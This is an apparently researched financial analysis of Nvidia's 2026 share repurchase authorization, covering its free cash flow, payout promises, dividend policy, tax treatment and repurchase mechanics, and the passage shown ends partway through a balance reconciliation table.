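# How Nvidia divided its cash around the $235 billion share repurchase program of September 2026

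## The September 2026 decision and the cash behind it

Nvidia designs processors for artificial intelligence and other heavy computing, and sells most of them to data center operators. On September 28, 2026, its board authorized the company to spend another $150 billion on buying back its own shares. This brought the total authorization, including the unspent amount from earlier approvals, to $235 billion, which Nvidia expected to use by the end of January 2028.

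In a share repurchase, or buyback, a company pays cash for its own shares. This reduces the number of shares outstanding, so each remaining share represents a larger portion of the company's profit. A dividend pays shareholders a fixed sum per share and leaves the number of shares unchanged. A company's board authorizes management to spend up to a set amount on repurchases, but the authorization doesn't oblige the company to buy shares or set money aside for them. Nvidia has to pay for each purchase with cash it has earned, saved or borrowed, and it needs the same cash to pay suppliers, develop new products and buy stakes in other companies.

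### What the board approved

NVIDIA (2026) reported in its second-quarter results on August 26 that about $99.0 billion of its repurchase authorization was unused as of July 26. Adding $150 billion would have brought this to $249 billion, so the announced total of $235 billion implies that the company used about $14 billion in the nine weeks after July 26. It had $227.3 billion left on October 25, according to its third-quarter results.

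According to the Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026), Nvidia expects to carry out the program through its financial year ending January 30, 2028, about 16 months after the announcement. The authorization has no expiry date, and Nvidia could buy more slowly or stop without breaking a promise to its board. The article gives a total and an end date but no monthly or quarterly schedule of amounts.

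Nvidia called the $150 billion increase the largest ever. The previous record was Apple's approval of $110 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record US$150B as AI boom fuels growth* (2026). Both figures are amounts authorized rather than spent, so a company that renews a smaller authorization every year may end up buying back more stock.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then its chief executive, attributed the company's growth to a "once-in-a-generation platform shift" toward AI and accelerated computing. He said that Nvidia generated enough cash both to invest in the technologies behind that shift and to return capital to shareholders, and that the authorization reflected confidence in the long-term opportunity. His statement gave no ratio or order of priority for the two uses. *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback* (Hoffman, 2026)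 described the decision as Huang's bet on funding large parts of the AI buildout while still rewarding Nvidia's shareholders.

Huang stepped down as chief executive later that autumn. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was also interim chief executive when the third-quarter results came out on November 17. Huang had returned by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026), and Kress told investors that the company's plans were intact.

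### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, according to NVIDIA's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Fiscal 2027 therefore covers most of calendar 2026. Its first three quarters ended on April 26, July 26 and October 25, and its fourth ends on January 31, 2027. Fiscal 2028 ends on January 30, 2028.

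The Sunday rule occasionally produces a 53-week year, and fiscal 2027 is one. The extra week falls in the fourth quarter, which has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so its figures are slightly inflated compared with those of earlier quarters.

### From revenue to profit

Revenue is the value of what Nvidia delivered in a period, whether or not customers have paid for it yet. Subtracting the cost of revenue, mainly the cost of having the products made, gives gross profit. Gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue. Subtracting operating expenses, which cover research and development, selling, and administration, from gross profit gives operating income, the profit from the business itself. Adding interest and investment gains and subtracting income tax gives net income.

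The figures for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 are in billions of dollars and come from NVIDIA's two quarterly releases. The third-quarter production cost is calculated from the reported gross margin of 74.8%. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Cost of revenue | −20.5 | −24.1 | −29.2 |
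| Operating expenses | −7.6 | −8.4 | −9.2 |
| Operating income | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Other income, less income tax | +4.8 | −4.0 | −12.2 |
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |

Production costs were about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue and operating expenses were 8 or 9 cents, leaving roughly 66 cents as operating income. Research and development made up more than four fifths of operating expenses, at $6.3 billion in the first quarter and $7.1 billion in the second. Income tax in those quarters was $11.6 billion and $11.8 billion.

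Operating income rose steadily, by 19% and then by 22%, but net income did not because it includes gains on investments, shown in the row above it in the table. Nvidia owns shares in many other companies, and accounting rules require it to record changes in their value as gains or losses even when it sells nothing. Those gains were $15.9 billion in the first quarter and $7.8 billion in the second. They almost vanished in the third, when earnings per share were $2.70 under American accounting rules (GAAP) and $2.68 on Nvidia's adjusted measure, which excludes such gains. Adjusted profit rose by 18% between the first and second quarters, from $45.5 billion to $54.0 billion, while GAAP net income rose by 2%.

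Nvidia receives no cash from gains on shares it still holds. Comparing its first-quarter net income with the repurchase program would therefore count almost $16 billion that the company could not spend.

### From profit to free cash flow

Nvidia and its investors use free cash flow to measure the company's spendable money. To calculate it, Nvidia takes net cash from operating activities, which is the cash received from customers minus the cash paid to suppliers, staff and tax authorities. It then subtracts purchases of property, equipment and intangible assets, and principal repayments on any such purchases it pays for in instalments. This is Nvidia's own definition, and other companies may use a different one.

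To get from net income to free cash flow, Nvidia subtracts gains that brought in no cash and adds back costs that used none, such as depreciation and pay in shares. It also adjusts for the time between booking a sale or a cost and settling it. If Nvidia delivers a rack of processors in July and the customer pays in September, the revenue and profit belong to July's quarter and the cash to September's. Until the customer pays, the amount owed appears on the balance sheet as a receivable. Inventory also ties up cash, because Nvidia pays for components before it sells the finished product but records them as a cost of revenue only at the sale. Bills that Nvidia has booked but not yet paid keep cash in the company until it pays them.

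The next table shows those steps for the first two quarters, in billions of dollars. For the first quarter, the lines between net income and cash from operations are NVIDIA's half-year figures minus its second-quarter figures.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Gains on shares in other companies | −15.9 | −7.8 |
| Costs that used no cash, and deferred tax | +4.4 | +2.9 |
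| Growth in receivables | −2.2 | −22.3 |
| Growth in inventory | −4.4 | −5.8 |
| Prepayments and other assets | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| Growth in unpaid bills and other liabilities | +11.2 | +2.9 |
| Cash from operations | 50.3 | 24.1 |
| Capital spending | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Free cash flow | 48.6 | 21.3 |

Free cash flow fell by $27.2 billion from one quarter to the next, even though net income rose by $1.4 billion. Capital spending accounts for less than $1 billion of the fall. Nvidia leaves most manufacturing to other companies and spends little on plant and equipment for its size.

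Receivables account for most of it. They grew by $2.2 billion in the first quarter and by $22.3 billion in the second, to $63.1 billion. The investor Tunguz (2026) expressed the change in days of sales outstanding (receivables divided by revenue, times the number of days in the quarter), which rose from 45 to 60. Had customers kept paying at the first quarter's pace, the rise in revenue alone would have added about $7 billion to receivables. The other $15 billion came from Nvidia waiting longer to be paid.

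Tunguz attributes the wait to a change in customers. Revenue from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, grew by 13% over the quarter, while revenue from everyone else grew by 25%. On this reading, Nvidia gave the newer buyers more time to pay. Deliveries bunched late in the quarter would also raise the ratio, because those invoices would not yet be due, so softer terms may not explain all of the 15 days. But the customer mix kept shifting toward buyers other than hyperscalers in the third quarter. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data center products, while AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

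Unpaid bills explain another part of the drop, because they raised free cash flow by an unusual amount in the first quarter. Nvidia's liabilities to suppliers and others grew by $11.2 billion in those three months, which lifted free cash flow above the quarter's adjusted profit. That boost largely ended in the second quarter. A similar pattern appeared a year earlier, when accrued liabilities rose and then fell, and free cash flow dropped from $26.1 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 to $13.5 billion in the second. Two years are weak evidence that the pattern is seasonal, but they are reason enough not to estimate a year's free cash flow by multiplying a single quarter's by four.

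Even over the half-year, which smooths out the swings between quarters, Nvidia turned a smaller share of its profit into cash than it had a year before. The half-year total of $69.9 billion was 70% of adjusted profit, down from 90% in the first half of fiscal 2026.

Third-quarter free cash flow can be roughly estimated from the balance sheet. According to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's filings, receivables rose to $81 billion and inventory to $39.7 billion. Those are increases of about $18 billion and $8 billion. Subtracting both from net income of $65.3 billion leaves about $39 billion. Other cash-flow items, including prepayments, unpaid bills and capital spending, added almost $13 billion in the first quarter and subtracted more than $2 billion in the second. If their third-quarter total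 fell between those two figures, free cash flow was between $37 billion and $52 billion. This suggests that free cash flow recovered from the second quarter but was still lower than profit. The figure in Nvidia's cash-flow statement for the quarter takes precedence over this estimate.

The wait for payment grew again, though by less than before, from 60 days at the end of July to about 64 at the end of October, by the same calculation. Of the $18 billion increase in receivables, about $13 billion would have come from higher sales even if customers had kept paying at the same pace, and the other $5 billion from slower payment. Insider links the increase to the launch of Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of data center systems, and to longer payment terms for customers that Nvidia considers reliable. Inventory also rose because Nvidia stocked up for the Rubin launch.

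Free cash flow lags behind profit while sales grow quickly, because the cash Nvidia collects each quarter is for an earlier, smaller quarter's deliveries. If sales level off, receivables stop growing and free cash flow catches up, provided customers pay. A fast-growing Nvidia can therefore report record profits and have much less cash than that to spend on its own shares.

### Which reinvestment comes before free cash flow

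Free cash flow is what is left after a good deal of reinvestment. Research salaries are subtracted as an operating expense, inventory growth and advance payments as changes in operating assets, and new buildings and machines, in the final step, as capital spending. In the first half of fiscal 2027, these items totaled about $34.6 billion: $13.4 billion for research and development, $10.2 billion for inventory, $6.5 billion for prepayments and other assets, and $4.5 billion for capital spending.

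Nvidia has promised shareholders about half of its free cash flow, which is a smaller share of the cash it had before reinvestment. For the first half of the year, 50% of free cash flow would have been about $35 billion, or about a third of the roughly $104 billion Nvidia had before the four kinds of reinvestment. The calculation is approximate, because part of the research expense is pay in shares and because research spending lowers the tax bill. Including the credit Nvidia gave its customers, another $24.6 billion of receivables, would lower the proportion to little more than a quarter.

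Some uses of cash are not deducted in calculating free cash flow, and these compete with payouts to shareholders for it. The largest is buying stakes in other companies. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on such stakes in the half-year and received $7.2 billion from selling them. Other uses include acquisitions of whole companies and a $2.9 billion payment, listed under financing cash flows, connected with Groq, a designer of AI chips.

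Whether a use of cash lowers free cash flow depends on its accounting category, not its business purpose. Suppose Nvidia wants to help a young cloud company buy more processors. If it gives the customer two more months to pay, free cash flow is lower until the customer pays, and so is the half of it promised to shareholders. If Nvidia buys shares in the customer instead, free cash flow is unchanged, or even rises when the customer spends the money on Nvidia's products. Similarly, prepaying a memory maker lowers free cash flow, but investing in its shares does not.

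Free cash flow excludes payments that Nvidia has committed to but not yet made. Its supply commitments, which stood at $390 billion in October, reduce free cash flow only when the company pays for the components, either in advance or on delivery. Free cash flow may therefore be high in one quarter even if large payments fall due over the next several.

### Cash, securities and debt

On July 26, 2026, Nvidia held $22.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $34.1 billion in marketable debt securities, such as bonds it could sell quickly. These totaled $56.6 billion, and its debt was $33.4 billion. Six months earlier, on January 25, it had held $49.7 billion and owed $8.5 billion.

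The reserve grew by $6.9 billion, but Nvidia had borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. Net of debt, the reserve fell from $41.2 billion to $23.2 billion over the half-year, even though Nvidia generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow. The company spent $45.3 billion on repurchases and dividends and $35.2 billion, net of sales, on stakes in other companies, which together exceeded free cash flow by about $10.6 billion. It also paid $4.5 billion in taxes related to employees' share awards. The Groq payment and small acquisitions accounted for most of the rest of the decline.

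In the first half of fiscal 2027, before the board approved the larger program, Nvidia paid for its repurchases and investments partly by borrowing. It was not short of money. Its debt in July was less than one quarter's operating income, and $32.4 billion of that debt was long-term and not due within a year.

The company also owned $42.8 billion of marketable shares and $51.2 billion of securities that do not trade on a market. Some totals for "cash and securities" include the marketable shares and reach about $99 billion. These shares are less dependable than the bonds, which will return a known sum on a known date. Many of the shares are in companies that depend on the same demand for AI as Nvidia, so in a downturn they would probably lose value just when Nvidia's free cash flow was weakening.

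### The outlook for revenue and margins

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, with a gross margin between 71% and 72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion. These figures assume no sales of data center processors to China and come from the company's release, as reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

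The $130 billion midpoint is 12% above third-quarter revenue, but the fourth quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would grow by about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The lower margin matters more for cash. At 71.5%, and after operating expenses, Nvidia would earn about $82 billion of operating income, up 6% from $77.5 billion but slightly less per week than in the third quarter. Its recent forecasts have tended to be cautious. In August it predicted $108 billion of revenue and a 74% margin for the third quarter, and it reported $115.8 billion and 74.8%.

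The program runs mostly through fiscal 2028, for which Nvidia has forecast a growth rate but no dollar figure. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70%. This was its first year-ahead forecast, and *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) put it at $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected. Kress told analysts on the August 26 call that supply would probably remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026). Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% with its third-quarter results (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that Kress repeated the higher figure at a UBS investor conference on December 1 and said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls.

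If the fourth quarter comes in at the midpoint, revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. Growth of 70% would then bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $720 billion, and growth of 75% to about $741 billion. The share of revenue that will become free cash flow is much less certain. It was 59% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and 22% in the second. Neither rate is likely to hold for a whole year, but on revenue of $741 billion, the first-quarter rate would produce about $441 billion and the second-quarter rate about $164 billion, a difference larger than the $235 billion program.

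## The promise to return half of free cash flow, and the dividend

In May 2026, Nvidia's executives said the company planned to return 50% of its free cash flow to shareholders during the calendar year. The 50% includes both repurchases and dividends, with no fixed split between them. That month, Nvidia also raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share.

### How the promise changed between May and August

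On Nvidia's earnings call six months earlier, in November 2025, management said it expected to generate significant free cash flow, according to the summary in Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Huang named the supply chain, repurchases and investments in partners as uses for the money, but didn't say what portion shareholders would get.

The May plan set a percentage for a single year. NVIDIA's written results of May 20 announced the higher dividend and another $80 billion of repurchase authorization, but didn't include the plan. The results list future dividends and "other returns to stockholders" among the forward-looking statements that may prove wrong.

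In June, Huang said Nvidia would return 50% or more of its free cash flow "this year, next year, and beyond". This made 50% a minimum rather than a target and removed the end date. In August, Kress said Nvidia had returned 60% so far that year and that excess cash would also go to shareholders.

Shareholders can check each year's cash-flow statement to see whether Nvidia returned the promised 50% of free cash flow, but they can't enforce the promise. The board still has to declare each dividend, and management decides when to buy shares.

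The promise about excess cash is harder to check, because cash is "excess" only after management decides how much to keep for suppliers, acquisitions, stakes in other companies and a reserve. Nvidia could raise any of these amounts without breaking the promise. If it had paid shareholders exactly 50% of free cash flow in the first half of fiscal 2027, its purchases of stakes in other companies would have used up the rest.

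### What Nvidia has paid out

The payout share is repurchases plus dividends, divided by free cash flow over the same period. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and those up to July 2026 come from Nvidia's cash-flow statements. For the third quarter, Nvidia reported returning $28.1 billion in total. The split between repurchases and dividends is an estimate, and so is the free cash flow, a range worked out earlier from the balance sheet.

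| Period | Repurchases | Dividends | Free cash flow | Payout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 33.7 | 0.8 | 60.7 | 57% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 40.1 | 1.0 | 96.6 | 43% |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | 19.3 | 0.2 | 48.6 | 40% |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 19.7 | 6.0 | 21.3 | 121% |
| Fiscal 2027, first half | 39.0 | 6.3 | 69.9 | 65% |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | about 22 | about 6 | 37 to 52 | 54% to 76% |

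Returning 50% of free cash flow is not high by Nvidia's standards. The company returned 57% in fiscal 2025, before it had promised anything. The share was lower in fiscal 2026 because of the last quarter. Nvidia returned 60% in the first nine months, but only 12% from late October 2025 to late January 2026, or $4.1 billion out of $34.9 billion. In those three months it paid $13.0 billion to Groq and bought $12.8 billion of shares in private companies. If the 50% minimum had applied to fiscal 2026, Nvidia would have had to return about $7 billion more to shareholders.

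The payout share swung in fiscal 2027 mostly because free cash flow did. The amount returned rose steadily, from about $20 billion to $26 billion and then $28 billion, while free cash flow more than halved in the second quarter as customers took longer to pay. That drop explains most of the rise in the payout share from 40% in the first quarter to 121% in the second. The promise covers a year, so the 40% in the first quarter didn't break it.

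Kress's figure of 60% is lower than the 65% in the table. Kress may have divided by cash from operations, before subtracting capital spending, which gives 61%, or may have been speaking loosely. Rounding in the amounts returned doesn't explain the gap. The results that Nvidia (2026) published in August give about $26.0 billion for the second quarter, slightly more than the $25.8 billion in the cash-flow statement, and using the larger amount would widen the gap. Both percentages are above 50%, so the difference doesn't affect whether Nvidia was keeping its promise.

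By the end of the third quarter, Nvidia had returned about $73 billion in fiscal 2027. That would be half of $147 billion in free cash flow, but free cash flow for the nine months was probably between $107 billion and $122 billion. The dividend due in December adds $6 billion. Nvidia could generate roughly $37 billion to $52 billion of free cash flow in the fourth quarter, buy no shares, and still have returned 50% for the year.

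Completing the repurchase program would take much more than that. The $227.3 billion of authorization left in October and about $30 billion for five quarterly dividends through January 2028 make $257 billion in all. On the company's own forecasts, revenue over those five quarters would be about $871 billion. What portion of free cash flow the $257 billion represents depends on how much of the revenue turns into cash:

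| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Free cash flow over five quarters | Payout share if Nvidia completes the program |
|---|---|---|
| 59%, as in the first quarter | $518 billion | 50% |
| 39%, as in the first half | $342 billion | 75% |
| 22%, as in the second quarter | $193 billion | 133% |

So Nvidia could complete the program by returning the minimum, half of its free cash flow, only if it kept turning revenue into cash at the rate of the first quarter of fiscal 2027 for more than a year. At the half-year rate, it would have to return three quarters, leaving about $85 billion for stakes in other companies, acquisitions and the reserve.

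### The rise from 1 cent to 25 cents

Nvidia has paid a dividend since 2012, but for years it was very small. After a ten-for-one share split in June 2024, it was 1 cent a share per quarter. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia paid $974 million in dividends, or 2.4% of the cash it returned to shareholders.

Nvidia paid the first 25-cent quarterly dividend on June 26, 2026 to everyone who owned its shares on June 4. Dividend payments rose from $243 million in the first quarter to $6.05 billion in the second. A full year at the new rate, starting with fiscal 2028, comes to $1 a share, or about $24 billion. Fiscal 2027 includes one payment at the old rate of 1 cent, so its four dividends add up to 76 cents a share, or about $18 billion.

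The dividend is still small relative to the share price. At the late-September price of about $225, $1 a year is a yield of 0.44%. The old dividend would have yielded less than 0.02%. By November 27 the price had fallen to $149.30, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Approves $150 Billion Buyback Ahead of Huang's Congressional Hearings* (2026), a headline that refers to the September authorization. At that price, the same dividend yields 0.67%.

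Dividends made up 23% of the cash returned in the second quarter and about 21% in the third. The dividend was 11% of adjusted earnings per share in the second quarter and 9% in the third. It would have had to rise to 30 cents a share to keep up with earnings growth between the two quarters.

The 25-fold increase mostly reflects how low the dividend had been. Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* (2026) described a common view on Wall Street that the increase was a possible sign of maturity. But a company that pays out a tenth of its profit as dividends can still spend the other nine tenths elsewhere.

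Nvidia's May and August results gave the date and amount of the next dividend but no schedule for raising it. Nvidia paid 25 cents again on October 1. In November it declared the same amount for December 23, even though the board had enlarged the repurchase authorization by then. Nvidia announced each of its 2026 dividends with quarterly results, so the next declaration would normally come with the fourth-quarter results. It published the previous year's fourth-quarter results on February 25.

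### Why companies avoid cutting dividends

A board can legally stop a regular dividend as easily as management can stop buying shares, but in practice companies treat the two very differently. Economists have studied the reasons since the 1950s.

John Lintner interviewed managers at 28 American companies for *Distribution of Incomes of Corporations Among Dividends, Retained Earnings, and Taxes* (1956). The managers didn't work out each year's dividend from scratch. They started from the existing one and asked whether there was good reason to change it. Most had a long-run target for the portion of profit to pay out, and they moved toward it gradually, because they believed that shareholders valued a steady dividend and would punish a cut. Lintner expressed this as an equation:

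change in dividend = a + c × (r × profit − last year's dividend)

Here *r* is the target portion of profit and *c* is the fraction of the gap that the company closes each year. The constant *a* is usually positive because companies are more willing to raise dividends than to cut them. Lintner estimated that between the world wars, American companies as a whole had a target of about 50% and closed about 30% of the gap each year.

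Suppose a company with those values earns $10 a share and paid a $2 dividend last year. Its target is $5, which is $3 more than it paid. Leaving out the constant, it raises the dividend by 90 cents, to $2.90. If profit then falls to $6, the target falls to $3, which is still above the current dividend, so the dividend rises to $2.93. The company avoids a cut despite a 40% drop in profit because it raised the dividend slowly while profits were high. Economists call this dividend smoothing.

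Managers have reason to be cautious about dividends because of how share prices react. In *Price Reactions to Dividend Initiations and Omissions* (1995), Michaely, Thaler and Womack found that shares fell by about 7% over the three days around the announcement that a company was dropping its dividend, but rose by only about 3% when a company started one. Investors probably react more to the news behind the decision than to the lost cash, since a board known to hate cutting dividends will do so only when it expects trouble to last. This reluctance reinforces itself, because investors find cuts more alarming when they are rare.

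Brav, Graham and colleagues surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed another 23 for *Payout Policy in the 21st Century* (2005), half a century after Lintner's study. The executives considered maintaining the dividend about as important as investment. They bought back shares with whatever was left after investing, and many preferred repurchases for their flexibility. Dividends were less closely tied to profit than in the 1950s, but executives were still reluctant to cut them.

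Nvidia can cut its repurchases sharply without having to announce it. It spent about $12.5 billion on its shares in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and $3.8 billion in the fourth, a drop of 69%, while the dividend stayed at 1 cent. A cut that large in a dividend that investors relied on would have been a major event.

Returning exactly half of free cash flow each quarter would be especially awkward through dividends alone. Half of free cash flow was about $1.00 a share in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and 44 cents in the second, so Nvidia would have had to cut its dividend by more than half in a quarter when operating income rose.

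### How the United States taxes each method

Most American shareholders pay federal tax on dividends at 0%, 15% or 20%, depending on their income, and those with high incomes pay a further 3.8%. The same rates apply to gains on shares held for more than a year. Repurchases still usually lead to less tax, because shareholders who sell are taxed only on their gain, and those who keep their shares owe no tax on theirs until they sell.

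An investor who bought 100 Nvidia shares at $125 each and still holds them at $225 would receive $100 from a dividend of $1 a share and owe $15 in tax at a 15% rate. If Nvidia spends the same money on repurchases instead, an investor who keeps all 100 shares owes nothing that year and owns a slightly larger portion of the company. An investor who wants the cash can sell $100 worth of shares. Only about $44 of that is gain, so the tax is less than $7. Investors who never sell may avoid tax on the gain, since their heirs can generally treat the value at death as the purchase price.

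Many shareholders, such as pension funds and individual retirement accounts, have less tax reason to prefer repurchases because they generally pay no tax on dividends or gains as they receive them. Foreign investors often have a stronger reason. The United States withholds 30% of their dividends, or less under many tax treaties, but usually doesn't tax their gains from selling shares on the market.

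Since 2023, companies have also paid a 1% federal tax on the value of the shares they buy back, minus the value of any they issue. On Nvidia's $39 billion of repurchases in the first half of fiscal 2027, the tax would be at most $390 million. It offsets only a small part of the advantage repurchases have for shareholders who pay tax on dividends. Executives surveyed by Brav, Graham and colleagues considered taxes secondary, so taxes probably explain less of the preference for repurchases than flexibility does.

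### Choosing between them when future cash is uncertain

A regular dividend suits cash that a company expects to keep earning, and repurchases suit cash that may not come again. In *Financial Flexibility and the Choice Between Dividends and Stock Repurchases* (2000), Jagannathan, Stephens and Weisbach found that American companies with steadier operating cash flows tended to pay dividends, while those with more temporary and volatile cash flows tended to buy back shares.

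Nvidia's enormous cash flows depend on how long customers keep spending heavily on AI. If the company paid out $235 billion as regular dividends over 16 months, shareholders would receive almost $10 a share. It would then have to find a similar amount for the next 16 months or announce a cut. With repurchases, it can buy less when the program ends.

A special dividend, which a company labels as a one-off, would also avoid creating an expectation. But it would make the whole tax bill due sooner for shareholders who owe tax on dividends, and Nvidia would have to commit to the full amount when it declared the payment. Nvidia can spread repurchases over many months and adjust them as cash comes in.

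Nvidia's free cash flow easily covers its current dividend. The dividend costs about $6 billion a quarter, which was 28% of free cash flow in the weak second quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia could have paid it even from the $13.5 billion of free cash flow it generated a year earlier, when the company was half the size.

This flexibility has a drawback for shareholders. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones. He considered even a higher dividend a weak restraint because a company can cut it later, and debt a stronger one because lenders can go to court. By that standard, repurchases are the weakest restraint of the three. The argument applies to Nvidia only if its other investments earn poor returns, which was far from settled in late 2026. But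 the freedom to slow repurchases in a downturn also let the company return only 12% of its free cash flow in the quarter when it paid for Groq.

The number of shares a repurchase buys also depends on the share price. A billion dollars bought about 4.4 million Nvidia shares at $225, and would have bought 6.7 million at the late-November price. A dividend pays the same 25 cents a share at either price. When Nvidia buys its own shares at a price that later proves too high, the shareholders who sold gain at the expense of those who kept theirs.

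## How the repurchase program works and how fast it must run

Once the board has approved a limit, Nvidia hires a bank or broker to buy the shares, usually on a stock exchange or another trading venue, from whoever is selling. Nvidia normally pays for the shares and receives them one business day after the trade.

Nvidia removes the shares it buys from its share count. Its balance sheet lists no treasury stock, meaning repurchased shares that a company keeps and can reissue later. The purchases reduce Nvidia's cash and shareholders' equity (assets minus liabilities), but they don't reduce net income because they aren't an expense.

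### The methods Nvidia can use

Nvidia can repurchase shares through open-market purchases, privately negotiated transactions, prearranged trading plans and structured repurchase agreements, according to its quarterly filing of August 26 (Nvidia, 2026). It didn't break down its spending by method. All purchases are subject to "market conditions, operating requirements and other investment opportunities", and Nvidia can suspend the program at any time.

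In an open-market purchase, the company's broker buys shares at the market price, and the company can change the pace from day to day. But a company often knows things that investors don't, such as its results for a quarter that has just ended. Trading on such information is illegal, so companies usually stop discretionary purchases for several weeks around each earnings report.

A prearranged plan lets them keep buying through those weeks. It is called a Rule 10b5-1 plan, after a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets. The company adopts the plan when it has no important undisclosed information, and gives a broker fixed instructions, such as to buy $200 million of shares a day when the price is below $200 and $400 million a day when it is below $170. The broker follows these instructions whatever the company learns later.

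Executives use the same kind of plan to sell their shares. Kress adopted one on June 16, 2026, that covers up to 375,439 shares and runs until December 2027. In its filing, Nvidia discloses these details for directors' and executives' plans but not for any plan the company itself may have.

In a privately negotiated transaction, Nvidia would agree on a price with a single large shareholder. Nvidia could buy a lot of stock this way without disturbing the market, but only if such a shareholder wanted to sell.

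Structured agreements include accelerated share repurchases, in which a company pays a bank at the start and gets most of the shares almost at once. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion when its shares cost $200, enough for 50 million shares. The bank borrows 40 million from other investors and delivers them within days. Over the next few months, it buys shares in the market to repay those investors. The total number of shares Nvidia receives depends on the average market price over that period, minus an agreed discount. If the discounted price is $160, Nvidia's $10 billion pays for 62.5 million shares, and the bank delivers the remaining 22.5 million.

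An accelerated contract shrinks the share count sooner, but the company pays upfront and can't easily reverse the decision. Nvidia has used such contracts before, including one for $750 million with Goldman Sachs in 2013. They are the least attractive way to spend a large authorization for a company that wants to be able to slow its repurchases.

Companies publish the monthly totals and average prices of their share repurchases in quarterly and annual reports, so a purchase can be more than three months old before shareholders learn of it. In 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that would have required daily figures, but a federal appeals court struck it down that December.

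### The safe harbor and the daily limit

A company that buys enough of its own stock can push up the price, and doing so deliberately is illegal market manipulation. The SEC's Rule 10b-18, which dates from 1982, gives companies a safe harbor. If they follow four conditions, the way they bought won't by itself count as manipulation:

- The company uses only one broker or dealer on any one day.
- It doesn't make the opening trade of the day, and it stays out of the last 10 minutes before the close. For thinly traded stocks, the period is 30 minutes.
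- It pays no more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher.
- It buys no more than 25% of the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous four calendar weeks. Once a week, it can make a single large block purchase instead.

A company that breaks a condition loses the protection for that day's purchases but hasn't necessarily broken the law. The safe harbor doesn't cover insider trading, so a company can meet all four conditions and still face a case over what it knew when it bought the shares.

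### The 1% excise tax

Nvidia includes the 1% federal tax on net repurchases in the recorded cost of the shares it repurchases, and said the tax was not significant in the first half of fiscal 2027.

The filing's figures imply a tax of about $160 million for the second quarter, or 0.8% of the purchases. Multiplying Nvidia's monthly average prices, which exclude the tax, by the number of shares bought gives $19.51 billion. The cost in its equity accounts, which includes the tax, was $19.67 billion. The tax is less than 1% of the purchases because shares issued to employees reduce the taxable amount.

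The tax on $235 billion of repurchases would be $2.35 billion at the full 1% rate, or about $1.9 billion at 0.8%. Either amount is less than half of one quarterly dividend and too small to affect whether Nvidia can complete the program.

### Five authorizations since 2023

The board has added to the authorization five times since 2023. The balances in the table are the unused authorization, in billions of dollars, at the end of the last quarter before each increase.

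| Increase | Amount | Balance before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 25 | 4.0 |
| August 2024 | 50 | 7.5 |
| August 2025 | 60 | 14.7 |
| May 2026 | 80 | 38.5 |
| September 2026 | 150 | 99.3 |

The first two amounts come from two Shacknews articles, *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $25 billion to share buyback program* (2023) and *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $50 billion to its share buyback program* (2024). The balances before May 2026 come from OpenCapital's *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit*, which compiles figures from Nvidia's reports. Nvidia (2026) gave the $38.5 billion balance when it announced the May increase.

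The increases total $365 billion. Adding the $4.0 billion left over from before August 2023 and subtracting what remained in October 2026 gives about $142 billion spent on repurchases in a little over three years. If each purchase counts against the oldest authorization first, Nvidia used up the $25 billion in about 14 months, the $50 billion in 16 or 17 months and the $60 billion in 14 months. Nvidia has allowed a similar time, 16 months, for the new program, but the amount is almost four times the largest authorization it has used up.

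In 2023 and 2024, the board also waited until Nvidia had only a few months of purchases left before authorizing more. In late September 2026, Nvidia had about $85 billion of authorization remaining, enough to keep buying at the third quarter's rate for almost another year. It therefore needed the increase only if it meant to buy much faster or wanted to show investors a longer commitment.

### Reconciling the balance

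The filing for the second quarter puts the unused authorization at $99.3 billion on July 26, slightly more than the "approximately $99.0 billion" in the results Nvidia released the same day. The filing's figure gives this reconciliation, in billions of dollars:

| | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| July 26 | | 99.3 |
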